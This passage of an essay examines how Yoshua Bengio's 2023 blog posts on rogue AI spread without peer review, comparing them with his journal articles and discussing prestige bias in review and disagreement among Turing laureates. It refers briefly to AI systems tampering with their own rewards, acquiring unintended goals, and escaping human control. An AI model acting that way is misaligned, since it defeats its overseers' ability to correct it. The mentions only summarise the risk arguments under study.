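Nothing shows that Bengio or the other essayists published on their own sites to avoid hostile referees, which would be the least flattering explanation. Bengio put his mathematical work on guardrails through review, and Sohl-Dickstein did the same with his later paper on incoherence. An essay on rogue AI could still easily have drawn a referee who thought the whole subject was silly, because many AI researchers in 2023 regarded talk of extinction as a misunderstanding of their work. ICML told its referees not to judge position papers by whether they agreed with them, which suggests the organisers thought some might. At the 2025 NeurIPS track, however, authors had at least as much to fear from referees who never replied.

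Conference anonymity rules may have been a bigger reason than hostility for these researchers to publish on their own sites. In the FAQ, Bengio tells the sceptic that he used to think the same way. This is persuasive because readers know who he is and what he used to work on, but he would have had to cut it from an anonymous ICML submission.

### When Bengio did use a journal

Bengio published the same concerns in two journals within about a year of his first posts on the subject. In October 2023 the Journal of Democracy, an edited quarterly on politics, published his article *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. In May 2024 Science published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which he wrote with Hinton and 23 others.

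The Journal of Democracy article is a better comparison because Bengio wrote it alone. He repeats the warning that people may lose control of superhuman AI, but leaves out the poll and its formula and gives much more attention to what AI could do to democracy and to the danger of a few people controlling the technology. He proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries to work on safe AI and on defences against rogue systems. He had already proposed such a network on his blog on 12 September.

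The Science article began as a position paper that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors released as a preprint in October 2023. Anyone could read the preprint during the seven months before Science published the article, so Bengio could publish quickly and still publish in a journal.

| | Bengio's posts of May and June 2023 | Science article, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1 | 25 |
| Arrival of superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence | Possible within this decade or the next |
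| How AI might become dangerous | Definitions, numbered claims, four routes and several analogies | A short summary |
| Money for safety | More research, with no fixed share | At least a third of AI research budgets at large companies and public funders |
| Role of governments | Bans, treaties, licensing and audits | Licensing, power to halt development, and security against foreign hackers |

The article is easier to act on because a minister can ask whether a company spends a third of its research budget on safety, but can do little with an analogy between AI and addiction. The forecast is also more cautious, since readers need only take a possibility seriously.

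The co-authors and the word limit could have produced these improvements without any review, so referees shouldn't be credited with them. Twenty-five people from different fields would have struggled to agree on one person's confidence interval, and a short policy article has no room for four routes. *Science* publishes such articles as commentary, which its editors don't always send to referees.

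Bengio seems to have chosen where to publish to suit his readers. If he had been avoiding criticism, he could have kept the two articles on his blog. He wrote for people interested in politics in one journal and for scientists and policymakers in the other, and in both he concentrated on what governments should do. The Science article offered few answers to sceptics who thought the danger was imaginary, but two months after it appeared, Bengio answered them at length on his blog.

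## How the authors' standing took the place of peer review

Peer review normally selects a text, corrects it and signals that it deserves some trust. Bengio's blog posts had only his own reputation behind them, unlike his article in *Science*, which also had the journal's. A famous name was enough to get the essays shared and taken seriously, but it did little to correct them.

### How readers found the posts

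Bengio published his post on rogue AI on 22 May 2023. The next day a LessWrong user called harfe copied the full text to the forum. In a one-sentence introduction, harfe called the post noteworthy because Bengio is "a famous ML [machine learning] expert" and was presenting his arguments for existential risk. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of forum posts read by text-to-speech software, released a version that included harfe's introduction. A week later the Center for AI Safety put the post first in its newsletter and introduced Bengio as a "renowned AI scientist".

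This kind of selection is very fast, and unlike a referee, harfe didn't have to say what was new in the post. But the people who passed it on already agreed with much of it. LessWrong users had been arguing about the subject for years, and the Center for AI Safety organised the one-sentence statement on extinction that Bengio signed that month. One commenter under the repost called it uniquely useful because it came from an AI person instead of an AI safety person. Another hoped that Bengio and Hinton would make safety research more respectable among their colleagues. These readers wanted something they could show to people who still needed persuading.

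A known name doesn't guarantee an audience, though. Steinhardt's essay on drives and misuse received no comments on the same forum.

### Prizes in place of a venue

Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview Bengio gave in autumn 2023, calls him the second-most cited living scientist in its subtitle. Bengio also cites his own credentials, mentioning the Turing Award on the title page of his July 2023 Senate testimony and again in the first sentence of the summary. Scholars do so as well. The introduction to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, attributes the warning to "Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Turing Laureate Yoshua Bengio".

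Catalogues make the posts look more like papers. Obvia, a research observatory in Quebec, cites Bengio's post on rogue AI as "Bengio, Y. (2023, May 22). How rogue AIs may arise. Yoshua Bengio." His name appears the second time where a journal's name would go in a reference to an article. Obvia lists the FAQ in the same format. It also lists *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, an essay Bengio adapted from the Senate testimony. A personal bibliography includes an abstract in its entry for the rogue AI post, as it might for a paper. None of these entries is misleading, but a student skimming them could easily miss that no referee had read the posts.

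No one appears to have published a count of how often scholarly papers, government reports or testimony cite the essays. A count would be hard to make because the main citation databases index journals and conference proceedings, not personal blogs. A few references are easy to trace; for example, Bengio refers readers of the FAQ to his own earlier post. Sohl-Dickstein's survey of animals and institutions has the strongest claim to be part of the scholarly literature, because he and his co-authors reprinted it in a refereed paper.

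Governments engaged with Bengio himself more visibly than with his posts. He testified in July 2023, the British government commissioned him in November to lead the international report on AI safety, and he spoke at a Senate forum in December. Officials could have chosen him for all three without having read his blog.

Retelling can also make a claim stronger. Bengio wrote that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals "could" behave in catastrophically harmful ways, and that he was making no claim about whether it would. In one sentence of its summary, the Center for AI Safety wrote that building such agents "would result in a catastrophe for humanity". Few readers would have noticed the difference, and the stronger claim now had Bengio's reputation behind it.

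### Eleven chosen readers and a thread of strangers

Bengio ends the rogue AI post by thanking Hinton and ten other people for feedback on the draft. Hinton had just begun giving his own warnings. Another reader, David Krueger, had been Bengio's master's student and had worried about AI risk for about a decade. Both probably knew more about it than most referees a conference could have found in 2023. But neither was likely to tell Bengio that his main conclusion was wrong, and he didn't need anyone's approval to publish.

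The eleven readers did not prevent the slip about timing described earlier, or a wrong reference. Where Bengio first mentions wireheading, he cites a 2012 paper on training large networks across many computers. He cites the right paper further down. The mistake is harmless, and referees miss such things too, but it is still in the current version even though he has renumbered other references around it.

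Bengio has improved other parts of the text by making them more careful. The first version treated losing control of AI as another name for existential risk, while the current one calls it "an important case" of that risk. The first version also stated that rogue AIs are goal-driven, while the current one limits this claim to the most likely cases. He added no note explaining when or why he made either change, and the copies on LessWrong and in the podcast still have the old wording. A journal would normally publish a notice when it corrected an article.

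Strangers on forums offered some of the best criticism. One objected that defenders would have powerful AI too, which Bengio took up in the FAQ. Another responded to his treatment of more than two decades of work as a sign that alignment is difficult, pointing out that very few people had been doing that work. Slow progress by a small group is weak evidence that a problem is hard. A referee would probably have asked Bengio to respond to this, but his sentence is unchanged in the current version.

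A third reader thought the post neglected inner misalignment, in which training gives a system a different goal from the one the developers rewarded. Someone else replied that this falls under the general point that nobody knows how to align AI, and that adding more would make the post a worse introduction. Both comments are reasonable, and no editor was responsible for deciding between them.

| | Readers Bengio chose | Conference referees | Forum commenters |
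|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The author | The organisers | They select themselves |
| When they comment | Before publication | Before acceptance | After publication |
| Whether they know who wrote the text | Yes | Not officially | Yes |
| Whether the author can ignore them | Yes | Only at the risk of rejection | Yes |
| Whether outsiders can read the criticism | No | At some conferences | Yes |

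In the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) for the December forum, Bengio thanks thirteen readers, none of whom were among the eleven. That makes an echo chamber less likely, though he still chose every reader.

### One manuscript under three names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how much an author's name changes experts' opinion of the same text. Two of the researchers, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so differences in employer couldn't affect the result, and they kept the paper offline so nobody could look up who wrote it.

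The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, of whom 821 agreed and 534 sent in a report. In the cleanest comparison, the invitation named no author, and each reviewer then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
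| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on whether the data supported its conclusions, though everyone had the same data. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which people who know one good thing about someone assume other good things about them. They doubt that the reviewers were trying to please Smith, because he would never learn who they were.

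Researchers who answered the invitation were also more likely to agree to review when it named Smith. In that case 38.5% agreed, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

Huber and colleagues published the study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The experiment is strong, but it used one paper and one pair of authors, and it can't show which reviewers were right. If the paper was excellent, Smith's name led reviewers to the correct judgement, and those who saw no name were too harsh.

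### Famous authors at a computer science conference

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied the reviewing of 500 papers at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the programme committee into reviewers who could see the authors' names and reviewers who couldn't. Each paper was meant to have two reviewers of each kind, but 47 had only three reviewers in total.

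They defined a famous author as one with at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 publications overall, and 57 authors qualified. Seeing such a name multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63, after allowing for the paper's quality. For a paper with a 30% chance of a favourable score, that would raise the chance to about 41%. The estimate for fame is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.05 to 2.5. The multiplier was 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

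*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) challenges the statistics used by Tomkins and colleagues, who measured a paper's quality by the scores of reviewers who couldn't see the names. Two such reviewers often disagree. If famous authors do write better papers, and the scores capture only part of the difference, the test can attribute the rest to fame and find a bias where there is none. Reviewers also chose which papers to review, and those who could see names leaned towards papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups weren't directly comparable.

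Other evidence generally agrees with the WSDM result, but not always. In one experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe, two researchers resubmitted twelve papers by prestigious authors to the journals that had published them, using invented names and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. By contrast, a study of 1,498 economics papers found no significant difference between named and anonymous review for authors at top institutions. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that controlled experiments are scarce and can reach incompatible conclusions.

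The WSDM data also show that a venue's endorsement, which the essays lacked, can be a fairly weak signal. Scores from two reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the conference now called NeurIPS sent some papers through two separate committees, the results suggested that a second selection would have kept only 38–64% of the accepted papers.

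### From referees to blog readers

The finding that applies best to blog posts is that a famous name attracts readers. Researchers who had seen only the title and abstract were more willing to review Smith's paper, and someone deciding whether to open a blog post has about as much information. *The present and future of peer review* notes that small biases can accumulate into large disparities. A well-known author's post may gain a little each time someone decides whether to repost, summarise or catalogue it.

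The evidence is less clear on how much a name changes the opinion of someone who has read the whole post. Compared with no name, Smith's name roughly tripled the odds that a reviewer would not recommend rejection, while fame at WSDM had a much smaller effect. The two studies measured different outcomes, but Bengio's standing is much closer to Smith's than to that of someone with three papers at one conference. His essays also have no data to check, which leaves more room for a halo effect. Unlike referees, though, blog readers don't have to make a recommendation and can suspend judgement.

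Readers also choose which blogs to read. In the finance experiment, people who agreed to review the paper knowing that Inoua had written it judged it less harshly than people who learned his name only after agreeing. An unknown blogger may likewise have few but friendly readers, so a lack of fame could reduce the size of the audience more than its approval.

The largest difference is that neither experiment tested whether a reputation earned in one field carries over to another, as it does when someone trusts a computer scientist's opinion about terrorism, treaties or the collapse of democracy. Smith was an eminent economist, and his name was on a finance paper.

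### Named experts and public opinion

The public might respond to a famous scientist differently than a referee would, but the main experiments on messages about AI risk varied the subject of the message or how people encountered it, not who delivered it. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk in news headlines. Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

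*Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* describes ten surveys of 50 people each. By one of the study's measures, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware of the risk, depending on the media item. These figures count everyone whose answer rose, including people whose answer would have changed a little anyway. With 50 people in a group, some of the difference between items is probably due to chance.

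The Harvard event described earlier suggests that newcomers are the easiest to persuade. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the probability of catastrophe afterwards and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. Everyone attended the same event, so we can't separate the effect of the speakers' reputations from that of their arguments.

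None of these studies tested the same warning under different names, as Huber and colleagues did with the finance paper. AI researchers' names may also add little authority to a warning. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general, and that this did not improve between 2024 and 2025. People worried most about unintended consequences, which Bengio also warns about, so they may find his message believable even if they distrust his profession.

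### What a Turing Award is evidence of

Bengio won the Turing Award for helping to make neural networks work. Critics can fairly object that forecasting a social catastrophe is a different skill, because the outcome depends on how governments, companies and criminals behave. The reply is that some steps of the argument are technical, and people who build AI systems should know more about those than anyone else.

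Bengio's own poll shows the limits of this reply. Whether people will soon know how to build affordable superhuman AI (event A) is largely a technical question, and accidental misalignment (C) is partly one. Deliberate misuse (B) and society's defences (D) depend mostly on people and institutions, and D often affects the result most. A reader could reasonably give Bengio's opinion of A a lot of weight and his opinion of B and D about as much as any other thoughtful person's.

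Even on the technical questions, expertise in neural networks was not enough for Bengio to recognize the problem. He told Obsolete that five or ten years earlier he might have said people would simply build smarter machines "so that they will do what we want". He was already one of the world's leading experts on neural networks at that time. He began to see the difficulty when he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019, and he says people have to read about the subject before the risks make sense. If he is right, it matters how much an expert has studied AI risk, as well as how many prizes the expert has won.

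The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* partly supports him. It reports that many highly skilled machine learning researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried. Studying the risk may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it. The larger AI Impacts survey found no such pattern in its median estimates.

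In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends listening to the experts. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers estimated it at about one in 100 launches. Price acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed, but nobody has built the machine that Bengio fears. Price's rule is to listen to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are", and that is much harder to tell in AI.

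### Two laureates against one

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio for the same body of work, but he thinks the fear of catastrophe is misplaced. The award is therefore no more reason to believe one than the other.

Counting the laureates' opinions could overstate the support for the warning, because Hinton and Bengio, who agree, did not reach their opinions entirely separately. Hinton commented on Bengio's draft, and Bengio credits Hinton's talk with one of his arguments. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the warning is right, and treats each laureate's opinion as changing the odds by a factor of three. If the opinions were independent, Hinton's and Bengio's in favour and LeCun's against would raise the 10% to 25%. If Hinton's and Bengio's count as one, LeCun's cancels it and the chance stays at 10%.

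In his July testimony, Bengio even used LeCun's standing to support his case. He wrote that recent progress had led many top researchers, "including us three", to change their estimates of when AI might match people. All three may have changed their estimates, but a senator who read only that sentence would not have learned that LeCun rejected Bengio's conclusion.

Price has a better answer. He accepts that there are "major figures on both sides" but, like Bengio, puts the heavier burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger. On this view, LeCun would need a strong argument that he couldn't be mistaken, while Bengio would need only to show that the danger is plausible.

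This is a valid reason to study the risk, but it doesn't make Bengio's estimate more accurate than LeCun's. Price also relies on standing. He considers the objection that such a low bar would let any far-fetched disaster stop any project, and part of his answer is that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He defends those people by noting that Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, which shows that Russell isn't a crank but not that he is right.

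### The same warning before ChatGPT

Little in Bengio's first post on rogue AI was new. The post cites a 2014 paper on machines that tamper with their own rewards, a 2017 paper on AI systems that only answer questions, and 2019 works by Russell and Bostrom. Less famous people had been making similar arguments for longer, and Bengio was one of those who didn't listen. He told Obsolete that he "didn't really pay too much attention" to Krueger's concerns because the danger seemed so far away.

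A commenter under the LessWrong repost had a similar memory from a Canadian AI conference in 2014. The commenter, then a master's student, asked Bengio about the danger of an unfriendly AI. The commenter vaguely recalls that Bengio jokingly asked whether they were a journalist, then said that AI was still very far from anything like that.

Colleagues who ignored the argument from a student in 2014 and listened to it from a laureate in 2023 may have been responding to new models rather than to the laureate's fame. Bengio guesses that the share of machine learning researchers who pay attention to existential risk rose from about 0.1% to perhaps 5%, though he laughed as he gave the second figure. ChatGPT came out six months before his post, and GPT-4 two months before. Bengio says he was responding to the new models himself. He had read Russell, a very prominent computer scientist, four years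 earlier, and that did not lead him to warn the public.

The repost is slightly better evidence that the author's name mattered, because it controls for timing. LessWrong had many essays about dangerous AI in May 2023, all written after ChatGPT's release, and harfe cited the author's identity as the reason for copying this one.
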